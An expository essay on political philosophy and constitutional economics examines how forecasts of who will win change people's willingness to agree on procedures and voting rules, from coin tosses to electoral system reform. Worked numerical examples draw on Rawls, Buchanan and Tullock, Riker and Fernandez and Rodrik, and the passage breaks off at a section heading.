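# How predictable outcomes turn the choice of procedure into a choice of outcome

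## Choosing a procedure before its result is known

A procedure is a rule or process for reaching a decision, such as an election, a trial or a coin toss. People who disagree about what to decide can often agree on a procedure, partly because nobody yet knows whom it will favour.

Two flatmates, Ruth and Omar, share one concert ticket. Each values the evening at £100, but neither has the cash to buy the other out. They could sell the ticket for £60 and take £30 each. Instead they agree to toss a coin, with Ruth going if it lands heads and Omar if it lands tails. An even chance of a £100 evening is worth £50 to anyone who does not mind a gamble, so both prefer the toss to the sale.

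Then Omar learns what the coin will show. Ruth may have already tossed it and covered it with her palm, for example, and he saw it in the mirror behind her. If it is heads, going ahead means giving Ruth the ticket, and he would do better to talk her back into the sale. If it is tails, going ahead means taking the ticket for himself while appearing fair. Either way, when he chooses whether to go ahead with the toss, he is now choosing who goes to the concert.

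The coin is as well balanced as before, and as far as Ruth can tell the odds are still even. Omar would not need to be certain of heads to prefer the sale. If he has a tip that gives heads a probability of *p*, the toss is worth £100 × (1 − *p*) to him, which is less than the £30 from a sale once *p* passes 0.7, so even a fairly poor tip would turn him against the toss. If both of them have seen the coin, proposing the toss amounts to proposing a winner.

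### Features and expected results

Omar can judge the toss by its features: the coin is balanced, and the same rule applies whoever wins. He can also judge it by its expected result, meaning who will probably get the ticket and whether he likes that. The two judgements could not conflict while he knew nothing about who would win.

How the fairness of a procedure relates to the fairness of its outcome depends on the procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* sets out a classification by the American philosopher John Rawls. When a coin toss decides which team starts a game, neither team has a claim to go first, so the result is fair only because the toss produced it. Rawls called this pure procedural justice. Cutting a cake, by contrast, has a right answer, equal slices, and having the cutter take the last slice guarantees it. A criminal trial also aims at a right answer,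 convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent, but even a well-run trial sometimes reaches the wrong verdict.

If Omar sees a forecast of a coin toss, he learns only who will gain. But if someone learns that a coming trial will convict a man she knows to be innocent, she has a reason to object that is unrelated to her own advantage, because the forecast is evidence that the trial will go wrong. So people who stop supporting a procedure when they hear its likely result may be protecting their interests or responding to evidence about the procedure, and it can be hard for others to tell which.

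The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by social psychologists showing that fair treatment by an institution often matters more to people than the result they get from it. This offers some hope for agreement on procedures, though being content with how a court handled one's case is different from choosing a court while knowing its verdict.

People can also sense unfairness where there is none. In *An Illusion of Unfairness in Random Coin Flips*, Furrer, Wilson and Gilbert (2025) hypothesized that people are sensitive to who calls heads or tails and who flips the coin, even though the outcome is random. If Ruth finds out about the mirror, she will have a different kind of complaint, which is that Omar could decide whether to go through with the toss based on its result and she could not.

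### Endorsing a procedure in advance

*Advance endorsement* is agreeing to accept a procedure's result before anyone has run the procedure, as Ruth and Omar both did. *Neutral endorsement* is advance endorsement that a person would have given whichever result they expected.

The test for neutrality is hard to apply because it depends on what someone would have done. If Omar would have called off the toss when he expected heads, then his decision to go ahead when he expected tails was not neutral. Ruth had no forecast, so she never had to show whether she would have kept to the toss despite an unfavorable one. Without a forecast, a person who would toss for the ticket regardless and a person who would back out if the forecast were bad both agree to the toss. An endorsement made in ignorance is therefore not automatically neutral, although it can serve much the same purpose.

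Agreeing on a procedure before its result is known mostly benefits the loser, because it gives her a reason to accept the result. Suppose Ruth and Omar toss a coin for a concert ticket, and Ruth loses and asks why she should accept it. Omar can answer that she agreed to the toss when her chances were as good as his, and that he would have given up the ticket if he had lost. She can accept this without believing that he deserves the ticket or will enjoy the concert more. If she learns that he had already seen how the coin landed when they agreed, then the chances were equal only as far as she knew, and she has no reason to believe he would have given up the ticket. He may have endorsed the toss only because he knew he would win, which gives her no reason to accept the result.

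Someone who misses out on a concert ticket will at worst be upset, but a party that loses an election has to hand over the government, and a litigant who loses a case may have to hand over a house. Both need a reason to comply other than force, and it has to hold even if they think the result was wrong.

Before Ruth lifts her palm, the coin already lies one way up, so her chance of winning is even only in the sense that she doesn't know the result. Philosophers who write about lotteries disagree about whether that is enough to make the procedure fair to the loser. Some think it is, because if nobody could know the result, nobody could have rigged it. Others think a loser who never had a real chance has grounds for complaint, even if everyone was ignorant at the time. The disagreement seems pedantic for coins, but it matters more for any process whose result a good enough forecaster could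 have worked out beforehand.

### Choosing rules and deciding under them

Ruth and Omar might go further and agree to toss for every spare ticket that comes into the flat. They would then have made a rule, and each later toss would be a decision under it. *Constitutional choice* is the choice of rules for making later decisions. A country makes a constitutional choice when it decides how to elect its parliament, and an ordinary one when that parliament votes on a tax. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock expected people to agree more easily on general rules than on the choices they make under them.

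In *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, Vermeule (2001) discusses the American constitution's provisions for replacing a president who dies in office. Congress could still write a clear succession law after the death, but its members would then know who the possible successors were, and each could favour a friend. Vermeule also quotes Senator John Sherman, who in 1886 commended a bill on counting the votes in presidential elections because it came at the start of an administration, "when no party advantage can be derived from our decision".

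Electoral systems are constitutional rules too. Under plurality rule, which the British call first past the post, the candidate with the most votes in a district wins its seat, even with well under half the vote. In the 2024 British general election, this rule gave the Labour Party 411 of 650 seats (63.2 per cent) with 33.8 per cent of the vote, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Time for the UK to adopt Spain's electoral system*.

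Under proportional representation, parties receive seats roughly in proportion to their votes. International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, gives the example of a party that wins 30 per cent of the votes and receives about 30 per cent of the seats.

The difference is large enough to make or break a party. The BBC's *Biggest-ever gap between number of votes and MPs hits Reform and Greens* puts Reform UK, a right-wing challenger party, at 14 per cent of the votes in 2024 and 1 per cent of the seats. On strict proportion, and with everyone voting just as they did, Reform would have had about 90 seats and Labour about 220. (People would not have voted just as they did, since a different system gives them different reasons to back small parties, so these are rough figures.)

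A fair-minded person could admire either system. Plurality rule gives every district its own member, and proportional representation comes closer to giving every vote the same weight. But a party leader with a decent opinion poll can see which system would bring the party more seats. When such a leader praises proportional representation, the listener, like Ruth after she noticed the mirror, has reason to wonder whether the expected result is behind the choice.

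### Two kinds of veil

Writers on constitutions often say that people choose fairly "behind a veil". The phrase can mean two different things, and forecasting directly affects only one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people must agree on basic principles of justice without knowing their own class, race, sex, talents or religion, or what they value in life. They do know general facts about economics, psychology and the other sciences. Rawls argues that whatever they agree on will be fair, because none of them can tailor the principles to suit themselves.

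The economist John Harsanyi proposed a related device with a thinner veil, behind which the chooser knows everyone's desires and circumstances but not which person he is. Rawls wanted a thicker veil partly because unjust institutions may have shaped people's present desires, and principles based on those desires would then perpetuate the injustice.

Nobody has ever stood behind either veil, so critics have objected that an agreement nobody made cannot bind anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reply that the device creates no new obligations and only helps people work out what their existing convictions about justice commit them to.

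The *veil of uncertainty* is the real inability of people choosing a rule to tell how it will affect them, even though they know who they are. Buchanan and his co-authors, who used the term, thought this uncertainty made agreement more likely.

Vermeule uses two citizens, A and B, to contrast Rawls's veil of ignorance with real constitutions. Behind Rawls's veil, the person making a decision knows what A and B will each get from it but not whether she is A or B. Under real constitutions, she usually knows or can guess that she is A, but she is uncertain whether A or B will gain more.

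A forecast can remove a person's uncertainty about how a rule will affect her, but she can still apply the veil of ignorance by asking what she would choose if she did not know. If the answer goes against her known interests, following it may leave her much worse off, and no thought experiment can guarantee that she will act on it.

People also create real ignorance on purpose. Vermeule mentions examiners who mark scripts without names, orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen, and officials who put their investments in a blind trust so that they cannot tell which decisions would enrich them. The drawback is that information that would bias a decision may also improve it. These arrangements also depend on somebody being willing and able to keep the information hidden.

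### Procedures for moral reflection

Some procedures are meant to settle what is right, not only who gets what. A *reflection procedure* is a specified way of thinking through moral questions, alone or with others, whose conclusions are meant to guide later action.

Suppose the trustees of a large charitable foundation cannot agree on how much the suffering of farmed fish matters compared with that of people. They set up a panel of fifty members who will spend two years on the question, reading the best arguments they can find and questioning an AI adviser. At the end the panel votes, and a two-thirds majority fixes the foundation's spending for the next twenty years. The trustees must first decide who sits on the panel, in what order its members meet the arguments, whether the adviser may volunteer opinions, and what happens if two-thirds never agree. Any of these choices might affect the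 conclusion.

One much more ambitious scheme is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI do what people would agree on wanting if they knew more and had thought longer.

As long as the trustees don't know what the panel will conclude, those who care about fish and those who don't can endorse it for the same reasons, because it is careful, open to argument, and controlled by neither camp. Suppose an AI with an excellent forecasting record tells them, before any panel meets, that a panel drawn by lot from the public would almost certainly conclude that fish matter very little, and that a panel of moral philosophers would almost certainly conclude that they matter a lot. A trustee who then votes for the philosophers is in effect voting for the conclusion that fish matter a lot.

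This case resembles Omar and the mirror but differs in two ways. The trustees mainly stand to lose the success of their own moral views, and they may regard giving those up as wrong, not merely disappointing. The forecast also bears on the question itself, which a glimpse of a coin could not do. Two trustees could, in good faith, respond to it differently. One who thinks highly of the philosophers might take it as a reason to change her mind about fish straight away, while another who is quite sure that fish hardly matter might take it as a reason to think less of philosophers.

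If an AI could forecast what each reflection procedure would conclude, could anyone still endorse one neutrally? This is partly a factual question about how people behave when they can foresee what a rule will do, and how well people or machines can predict where a long moral argument will end. It also depends on whether neutral endorsement ever required ignorance of the result, or whether ignorance only made such endorsement easier to give and harder to check.

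## Theory: why uncertainty helps people agree on rules, and what a forecast does to the agreement

James Buchanan liked to explain constitutional choice with a game of poker, and Vanberg (2015), in *Constitutional Political Economy*, quotes one of his versions. The players have to agree on the rules before they can play. If someone proposes before the deal that twos should be wild, able to stand for any card, the players can only ask whether this would make a better game. Once the cards are dealt, a player holding a pair of twos will favor the rule because it improves their hand.

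### Why general and lasting rules attract agreement

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Gordon Tullock apply this reasoning to voting rules. Suppose a woman has to choose how many members of a group must consent before the group can act. As that number rises, she can expect less harm from decisions that go against her, and none under unanimity, when she can veto anything. But reaching agreement takes more time and effort, which rise steeply near unanimity because every member can then hold out for a better deal. She does best with the threshold that minimizes the total of the harm and the effort. She will want something close to unanimity for decisions that could take away her property. A lower threshold will do for the ordinary business of government, and Buchanan and Tullock see nothing special about 51 per cent.

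A voter who knew that she would always be on the winning side would expect no harm from a low threshold. Buchanan and Tullock assume that she doesn't know this and expects to win some votes and lose others, so she picks the rule that would best serve someone whose views fell at random. Other people in her position make the same calculation. The textbook chapter *The constitution as a utilitarian contract* explains that self-interest then leads each of them to choose rules that give weight to everyone's position.

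Buchanan and Tullock also describe what a person would have to know to prefer a rule that served only her own side. She would have to foresee which issues will come up, and how some of them will turn out under the rule that is best for people in general. She would have to dislike some of those results and know of another rule that would improve on them. Buchanan and Tullock accept that people often know this much. But she would have to be almost omniscient to be sure that her gains on those issues would outweigh her losses on all the others. Everyone else would also have to accept the rule.

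Better forecasting makes all of these conditions easier to meet except the last. Buchanan and Tullock assume that choosing a constitution requires unanimous consent. Under that assumption, even a person with a perfect forecast cannot impose a rule that harms her neighbours. If they have seen the forecast too, they will refuse, and the likely result is deadlock. In most countries, though, a parliamentary majority can rewrite at least some of the rules without anyone else's consent. If that majority can foresee the results, it will likely choose a partisan rule.

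Brennan and Buchanan (1985), in *The Reason of Rules*, illustrate one source of this uncertainty with a dairy farmer who opposes a cut in the support price for milk because it would almost certainly make him poorer. The same farmer might support a rule against government interference in any price. He would lose his milk subsidy but stop paying for other people's subsidies, and he can't easily tell whether he would gain overall. A rule's duration also creates uncertainty. A requirement to balance the budget only counts as a rule if it binds many budgets in a row, and nobody knows who will want to borrow in fifteen years.

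The people who draft a rule can partly control how much anyone can foresee about its effects. If forecasters learn to predict who will gain over the next five years, the drafters can propose a rule that lasts for thirty. This works only as long as the rule lasts beyond the period forecasters can predict and people believe that it will.

People who don't know where they will end up under a rule still care about risk, so they tend to choose arrangements they could live with in any position. Brennan and Buchanan imagine a rule under which a lottery selects one citizen to decide who goes to prison and for how long. Everyone has the same chance of becoming the jailer, but almost everyone would reject the rule, because the worst outcome would harm them far more than the best would benefit them.

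The argument has limits even without forecasting technology. Buchanan and Tullock say it has little relevance to a society split into fixed racial, religious or class blocs, one of which is already dominant. Members of that bloc can predict how they will fare under majority rule by counting heads. Some economists think this is the normal case. A 2010 post on Econlib argues that most constitutional rules exist to lock in existing political advantages. Testing that claim requires evidence from real constitutions.

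Uncertainty does not guarantee agreement. Müller (1999), in *Brauchen wir einen Schleier der Unkenntnis?* ("Do we need a veil of ignorance?"), analyses a simple model in which each person would do best by breaking a social contract that the others keep. He finds that people in the model may choose a discriminatory rule over a fair one even when they are uncertain about their own place, and that they may fail to agree on anything.

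### Interests and theories

Two people can disagree about a rule because they want different results, or because they want the same results but disagree about which rule would bring them about. Vanberg and Buchanan (1989), in *Interests and Theories in Constitutional Choice*, call these the interest component and the theory component of a choice, and complain that economists usually blend the two as "preferences". Separating them allows two accounts of why agreement matters in politics, one in which people with different interests strike a bargain and another in which people with different opinions talk until they find out who is right.

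Suppose two town councillors, Priya and Tom, are deciding whether the town should elect its council by ward or as a single district. Both want the council to spend less. Priya thinks ward councillors would each push for projects in their own wards, and Tom thinks they would watch spending more closely. Their dispute is about theories of how ward councillors would behave. Buchanan and Tullock expected that people could settle such disputes by analysis and discussion, and an accurate forecast of spending under each system would settle this one at once.

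But Priya and Tom belong to different parties. A model good enough to predict how each system would affect spending can probably also predict how many seats each party would win. If it shows that Priya's party would win under wards and Tom's would win without them, they will stop arguing about the effect on spending and start arguing about which party should win, which evidence can't settle.

Priya and Tom already know who they are and which party they want to win, but they don't know how the two systems would work. Their veil of uncertainty consists entirely of this gap, so anything that helps them understand the systems also reduces their uncertainty. Voigt (1998), in *Constitutional Law*, notes that the imaginary people in Rawls's and Buchanan's arguments have an odd mix of knowledge, since they understand how every rule works but know very little about their own position. Real councillors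 are closer to the opposite, and a forecast lets them understand the rules while still knowing their own position.

Ignorance also makes it easier to present an interest as a theory. If Tom opposes wards because his party would lose control of the council, he can say he is worried about spending. As long as nobody knows how wards would affect spending, Priya can't show that he is wrong, and she may not even suspect his motive. Once a forecast shows that wards would reduce spending, he has to give another reason or admit his real one.

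Mistaken beliefs can also produce agreement. Priya and Tom might both vote for wards because each believes wards would favour their own party. If Tom is wrong, a correct forecast would end his support. The forecast would not destroy a neutral endorsement of wards, because both councillors were backing them for party advantage.

Brennan and Buchanan also use disagreement about theories to answer a criticism of Rawls. Critics had complained that people behind his veil all know and want the same things, so they would automatically pick the same principles and there would be no real contract. Brennan and Buchanan reply that people's predictions about how institutions work always contain something subjective, so they still need to reach an agreement. This reply becomes weaker as the forecasts everyone shares get better. If everyone trusted one forecaster completely, a single person behind the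 veil could choose for all of them.

### Three flatmates and two voting rules

To put numbers on the argument, suppose Ruth and Omar, the flatmates with the concert ticket, have taken in a third flatmate, Lena. They expect someone to propose a change to the flat sooner or later, such as getting a dog, and they want to choose a voting rule in advance. Each is equally likely to favour or oppose the change, whatever the others think, and each cares equally about getting their way. The change needs two votes under majority rule and all three under unanimity.

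Ruth loses a majority vote only if both of the others disagree with her, which happens one time in four, so majority rule gives her a 3/4 chance of getting her way. If change needs unanimity, she always gets her way when she opposes a change. When she favours one, she gets her way only if both of the others favour it too, which happens one time in four. Her overall chance under unanimity is the average of 1 and 1/4, or 5/8. All three flatmates therefore prefer majority rule.

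| What Ruth knows about her own view | Chance of getting her way under majority rule | Chance if change needs unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3/4 | 5/8 |
| She will favour the change | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| She will oppose the change | 3/4 | 1 |

If Ruth learns that she will oppose the change, she switches to preferring unanimity, because it makes her certain of getting her way, while majority rule gives her only a 3/4 chance. *Constitutional Uncertainties*, a chapter on Buchanan and Tullock's theory, describes a general pattern in which people want a high threshold for proposals they dislike and a low one for proposals they like. Ruth can also prefer unanimity when she is unsure of her view. If she thinks she will oppose the change with probability *q*, unanimity gives her a chance of 1/4 + 3*q*/4, which is better than 3/4 when *q* is above 2/3.

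A forecast divides the flatmates over the rule only if it differs from one flatmate to another. Even if they learn that each of them is 90 per cent likely to oppose the change, majority rule still gives each of them a 91 per cent chance of getting their way, against 90.1 per cent under unanimity. The two rules give different results only when exactly two people favour the change, and in that case majority rule satisfies those two while unanimity satisfies only the third. When the forecast is the same for everybody, each flatmate is more likely to be one of the two than to be the third.

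Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority*, give the general result for people who care about a proposal to different degrees. Douglas Rae had shown in 1969 that simple majority rule is best when gains and losses are symmetrical. When they are not, let *G* be the average gain of those who would benefit, *L* the average loss of those who would suffer, and *n* the number of voters. The threshold that produces the greatest total benefit is *n* × *L* / (*L* + *G*), rounded up to a whole number of votes. With five voters, gains of €2 and losses of €5, this comes to 3.6, so the proposal should need four votes. (With three in favour, the group gains €6 and loses €10. With four, it gains €8 and loses €5.)

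The formula does not contain the probability that a voter will be for or against, which Engelmann and colleagues admit seems wrong at first. But if there will probably be more losers, they will also cast more votes, so they don't need a higher threshold to protect them. A group that knows the probable size of the two camps, and how strongly each camp feels, can therefore still agree on the best threshold, until its members find out which camp they will be in.

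### One rule for many decisions

The flatmates were choosing a rule for a single vote, whereas Buchanan and his co-authors had in mind rules for a long series of decisions. The length of the series matters a great deal.

Suppose the rule will govern ten proposals, on which the flatmates' views are independent and equally strong, and Ruth can foresee only that she will oppose some of them. On each proposal she knows she will oppose, her chance of getting her way is 1 under unanimity and 3/4 under majority rule, so unanimity is better for her by 1/4. On each of the others, her chance is 3/4 under majority rule and 5/8 under unanimity, so majority rule is better by 1/8. She therefore switches to unanimity only if she foresees opposing more than a third of the proposals, which here means at least four.

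Now suppose she can foresee her own view on all ten proposals. She will prefer unanimity only if she opposes at least seven of them, and the chance of that is about 17 per cent. Most people in her place would therefore still prefer majority rule, even if they knew their view on every proposal. With a hundred proposals, the chance that she would prefer unanimity falls to well under one in a thousand.

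Ruth stays in the agreement here because her interests balance out over time. Ignorance has the same effect because it makes her treat her interests as though they would balance out. Interests don't balance out when someone who loses one vote will probably lose the next for the same reason. This is true for a member of a permanent minority, and he only learns this sooner from a forecast. Interests also don't balance out when one decision matters far more than the rest. The charitable trustees' panel would vote once and fix spending for twenty years, so their case is closer to that of the flatmates with one proposal than to that of the flatmates with a hundred.

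### Before and after people learn their interests

Economists call a choice *ex ante* if people make it before learning their own stakes, and *interim* if each of them has learned her own stake but not the others'. Bengt Holmström and Roger Myerson worked out in 1983, in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, what it means for a rule to be efficient at each stage. A rule is ex ante efficient if no other workable rule would raise somebody's expected benefit without lowering anybody else's, as things look before anyone has learned anything. It is interim efficient if no other workable rule would do so once each person has learned her own stake, counting every stake that she might turn out to have. (A rule is workable, in their sense, only if it doesn't depend on people revealing things that they would do better to lie about.)

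Any rule that is ex ante efficient is also interim efficient, but many interim efficient rules are not ex ante efficient. This is because an interim improvement has to suit Ruth whether she turns out to favour the dog or oppose it, while an ex ante improvement only has to suit her on average. People therefore have more possible grounds for objecting to a change when they know more.

Suppose the flat already has a unanimity rule. Before the flatmates know their views, all three would gain by replacing it with majority rule, so unanimity is inefficient. Once they know their views, anyone who opposes the dog will refuse to give up her veto. Neither rule is then better for all three, so they can no longer agree to replace unanimity. A forecast can therefore keep a group's existing rule in place, even if all its members would have liked to replace it before the forecast arrived.

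If changing the rule also takes all three votes, the flatmates will now switch to majority rule only if they all favour the dog, in which case they would have got it under unanimity anyway. If Ruth favours the dog, she may realise that the others would give up their vetoes only if they wanted it too, so the new rule would gain her nothing. Holmström and Myerson call a rule *durable* if the people living under it would never unanimously approve a change to another one. They had to allow for this kind of inference, because someone who already knows her own interests reveals some of that knowledge whenever she proposes or accepts a rule.

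### How a forecast can leave everyone worse off

A flatmate who turns against majority rule because of a forecast expects to gain by switching. But a forecast can make everyone worse off on average, even if it is perfectly accurate and everyone sees it at the same time.

Suppose two factions in a provincial government have 100 million pounds to divide. If both agree, they split it equally. If either refuses, they hold an election that costs 10 million, and the winner takes all of the remaining 90 million. Suppose each faction values money at the square root of the amount in millions, so that the first 50 million matters more to it than the second. The equal split is then worth √50, or 7.07, to each faction. Winning the election is worth √90, or 9.49, and losing is worth 0.

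A faction whose chance of winning is *p* expects 9.49*p* from an election. This is less than the 7.07 it would get from the split as long as *p* is below about 0.745, so both factions prefer the split unless one of them is a clear favourite. If they valued each million equally, and so did not mind risk, the favourite would refuse the split once its chance rose above 50/90, or about 0.556. Two groups that dislike risk can therefore agree to the split even when they know quite a lot about who would win.

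In his later work, Buchanan came to think that an economist could justify a rule by showing that people *would* agree to it, without asking them. Voigt objects that the result then depends on the attitude to risk the economist assumes people have. An economist who wants a generous welfare state will assume that people fear risk, while one who wants to cut it will assume that they don't, and each will conclude that people would consent to the policy that economist prefers. With a 60 per cent favourite, a theorist could likewise conclude either that the two factions would agree or that they would refuse, by choosing what to assume about their attitudes to risk.

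Now suppose that somebody publishes a perfect forecast of the election before the factions decide. The faction that is going to win refuses to split, and the election goes ahead. Before the forecast comes out, each faction has an even chance of being the winner, so each expects half of 9.49, or 4.74, instead of the 7.07 it would have had without the forecast. In money, each has exchanged a certain 50 million for a gamble it values at 22.5 million. Both would have voted beforehand to suppress the forecast.

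Even an imperfect forecast can do this. If it picks the winner 74 per cent of the time, both factions still take the split and the forecast does no harm. At 75 per cent, the favourite refuses, and each side's expected value, judged beforehand, falls to 4.74. Greater accuracy doesn't lower it any further.

Factions that already know who will win an election could bargain to avoid wasting 10 million on it, but the bargain can't restore their protection against being the loser. They could agree on 95 million for the coming winner and 5 million for the coming loser, which would be better for both than holding the election. Before learning who will win, however, each faction would still face an even chance of 95 million or 5 million. That gives it an expected utility of 5.99, about the same as a certain 36 million.

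The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this effect in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971). Suppose ten neighbours know that one of their houses will burn down next year, at a cost of £200,000. If none of them knows which, each will gladly pay £20,000 into a common insurance fund. If they learn which house it is before they set up the fund, nine of them will keep their money and the tenth will lose £200,000. The information does not increase the neighbours' combined wealth, and it stops them from sharing the loss.

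Hirshleifer's neighbours cannot prevent the fire. If the owner could use the warning to repair faulty wiring, the information would save a house, and the neighbours might well be glad of it even though it came before the fund. Hirshleifer distinguished between information that only moves wealth from one person to another and information that helps people produce more. Forecasts about constitutions usually contain both kinds. A forecast that a voting system will produce chronic deadlock might save everyone from a bad choice, while a forecast of which party it will favour destroys the insurance that both parties could have had. Whether forecasts help or harm on balance depends on how much of the uncertainty was about the quality of the rule and how much was about who would win.

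The forecast can't harm the two factions if they have already signed a binding agreement to split the money. But the faction that is going to win would then gain 40 million by breaking the agreement, so they are protected only if it can be enforced. Van den Hauwe (1997), in *Public Choice, Constitutional Political Economy, and Law and Economics*, reports an argument by the economist Ronald Heiner that ignorance generally makes it easier to agree on a rule, but also makes people more likely to discover later that they made a mistake and stop complying. By that argument, a good forecast should make a rule harder to agree on, but people who do agree should be more likely to keep complying.

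Van den Hauwe also doubts that anyone can create real uncertainty when people write an actual constitution, and he describes an alternative that does not need it. If the members of a group can leave easily, for instance by moving to another province, nobody can exploit them very much, however much anyone can foresee. This protects people best when they all have equally good places to go. In the example of the two factions, refusing the split is a way of leaving, and the forecast makes leaving worth 90 million to one side and nothing to the other.

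As another remedy, Buchanan proposed forbidding laws that treat people unequally. Van den Hauwe illustrates this with a game in which two players get 3 each if they cooperate and 2 each if they try to exploit each other. A player who exploits a cooperative partner gets 4 and leaves the partner with 1. If a rule makes the unequal outcomes impossible, the players can only choose between 3 each and 2 each, and a forecast of who would have got the 4 is then useless. But a law can treat everyone alike on paper and still affect them very differently, as a uniform tax on milk would.

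### Riker's argument that rules inherit the conflict over results

The political scientist William Riker doubted that choosing rules was ever very different from choosing results. In *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* (1980), he started from the fact that majority voting often has no stable winner.

Suppose a committee of three must choose whether to build a library, a park or a swimming pool. Ana ranks them in that order. Ben prefers the park to the pool and the pool to the library. Carl prefers the pool to the library and the library to the park. In two-way votes, the library beats the park, the park beats the pool, and the pool beats the library. Whatever the committee builds, two members would prefer something else.

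The result therefore depends on the order of voting. If the committee votes on the library and the park first, the library wins and then loses to the pool. If it starts with the park and the pool, the park wins and then loses to the library. The option that comes in last always wins, so a rule about the order of business decides what gets built. (If the members vote strategically, a different order favours each option, but there is still one order for each.)

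The argument so far suggests that institutions matter a great deal. Riker then asked where institutions come from. Ana can see that she will get her library if it enters the voting last, so she wants that order. Ben wants the park to enter last, and Carl the pool. If the committee votes on the order of voting, its members rank the three orders exactly as they ranked the three buildings, and the majority preference cycles again. Riker called institutions "congealed tastes", and he expected people who kept losing under a rule to try to change it.

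Rules seem to last longer than ordinary decisions. Riker's explanation was that people take time to find out that a rule is working against them, so the instability of institutions becomes apparent more slowly than the instability of tastes. On this view, much of the stability of constitutions comes from poor forecasting. If Ana, Ben and Carl could not work out which order led to which building, they might agree to take the options alphabetically. A forecaster who could tell them on the first day what they would otherwise have learned over twenty years would remove the delay that, in Riker's explanation, helps rules last.

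Riker and Buchanan can both be right, because they are describing different conditions. Ana ranks the rules by the buildings they lead to because the rule governs a single decision and she can see exactly what the result will be. If the same order of business applied to fifty decisions on unrelated subjects, she would have much less reason to care which order it was. And if she thought one order was fairer than another, and cared about fairness for its own sake, her ranking of the rules would not depend only on her ranking of the buildings. Riker's argument leaves little room for such a motive. Judging how strong it is in practice requires evidence of what people do when they choose rules.

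### When uncertainty is what prevents agreement

In all these examples, people agree more easily when they know less. Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in *Resistance to Reform* (1991) that knowing less can also make agreement harder. They wanted to explain why governments so often fail to adopt reforms that turn out to be popular afterwards, such as opening a country to trade.

Suppose a reform would make 60 of a country's 100 workers £10 a week better off and the other 40 £10 a week worse off. If everyone knew who would gain, it would pass by 60 votes to 40. But suppose only 40 of the gainers know they will gain, perhaps because they already work in exporting industries. The remaining 60 workers know that 20 of them will gain and 40 will lose, but not which. Each of them has a one in three chance of gaining £10 a week and a two in three chance of losing £10 a week, for an expected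 loss of about £3.33 a week. All 60 vote against the reform, and it fails.

The workers in this example reject the reform even though none of them is afraid of risk or has made a mistake. If a dictator imposed the reform and then held a free vote on whether to keep it, it would survive by 60 votes to 40. Workers can also vote for a reform that looks good on average, only for a majority of them to lose from it. But they can repeal such a reform once they see its effects, whereas they never learn what they missed by rejecting a good one. Fernandez and Rodrik concluded that this kind of uncertainty favours the status quo.

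The reform fails because some workers know more than others. If none of the 100 workers knew anything about their own prospects, each would have a 60 per cent chance of gaining £10 and a 40 per cent chance of losing £10, for an expected gain of £2, and the reform would pass unanimously. It fails by 60 votes to 40 when only some workers know who will gain, and passes by 60 to 40 when everybody knows. A forecast that improved step by step could therefore change the result from pass to fail and back to pass.

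In this case, complete knowledge restores the majority but not the unanimous agreement. The 40 workers who will lose now know it, and they would block the reform if it needed everyone's consent. The gainers could afford to compensate them, since the reform brings in £600 a week and costs the losers £400. The same offer could have won over the 60 uncertain workers earlier, if they had believed it. But once the reform is in force, the 60 gainers have enough votes to stop the payments, so a worker who doubts that she will be one of them has good reason to vote no.

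## Historical record: parties choose electoral systems by the seats they expect

Riker expected people to rank rules by the results those rules would bring them. The choice of an electoral system is the best test of this, because the people choosing can often predict the results. They know roughly how many votes each party will get and where, so they can easily calculate the seats each party would win under each proposed system. Researchers can later repeat the calculation and compare it with how legislators voted, since governments publish election results and parliaments record who voted for which law.

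Parties that can predict their seats under each electoral system can often change the system too. The ACE Project's *Electoral Systems*, an online guide to running elections, explains that constitutions often fix much of a country's political framework, while changing the electoral system may take only an ordinary law.

Suppose a parliament of 100 members has three parties, the Blues, the Reds and the Yellows, and all three have seen the same forecast of next year's election. In 70 of the 100 districts, the Blues will get 45 per cent of the vote, the Reds 30 and the Yellows 25. In the other 30, the Reds will get 40 per cent, the Blues 35 and the Yellows 25.

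| Party | Seats now | Expected share of votes | Expected seats, plurality rule | Expected seats, proportional representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blues | 48 | 42% | 70 | 42 |
| Reds | 38 | 33% | 30 | 33 |
| Yellows | 14 | 25% | 0 | 25 |

(The Yellows won their present seats in local strongholds that they have since lost.) The last two columns use the same votes, but the Blues win a large majority under one system and need a coalition partner under the other.

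### The seat-maximising model

Benoit (2004), in *Models of electoral system change*, built a general theory on this kind of calculation. In his seat-maximising model, each party estimates how many seats it would win under the present system and each available alternative, and supports the one that gives it the most. The system changes when a group of parties would all gain seats from the same alternative and has enough power to adopt it under the rules for changing electoral laws. Otherwise, the present system stays.

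The Reds expect three more seats under proportional representation and the Yellows expect 25 more. Together they hold 52 seats, so they can pass the reform over the Blues' objections. Both would also gain from a mixed system that filled half the seats by district and half in proportion to votes, which would give them about 32 and 12. But each would do better under full proportional representation, so they choose that. If the constitution required a two-thirds majority for a new electoral law, the Blues could block any change with their 48 seats.

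The reform depends on the Reds, who stand to gain only three seats. Suppose a new poll puts them narrowly ahead in four districts they had expected to lose, while national vote shares barely change. They now expect 34 seats under plurality rule and 33 under proportional representation. According to the model, they switch sides and the reform fails, although nobody has offered a new argument about which system is fairer.

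Seat counts alone may wrongly predict which system the Reds prefer, though. Even after the new poll, plurality rule would give the Blues 66 seats and let them govern alone. Under proportional representation, the Reds and Yellows would together have 58 seats and could form a government. A Red leader who wanted to be a minister would gladly give up one seat for the chance to govern.

*From Plurality Rule to Proportional Representation* (Ergun 2008) models parties that care about both winning office and their share of seats. In this model, a single party in government that expects everyone's votes to stay the same never replaces plurality rule with proportional representation, but a coalition government might.

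### Why some ruling parties gave up plurality rule

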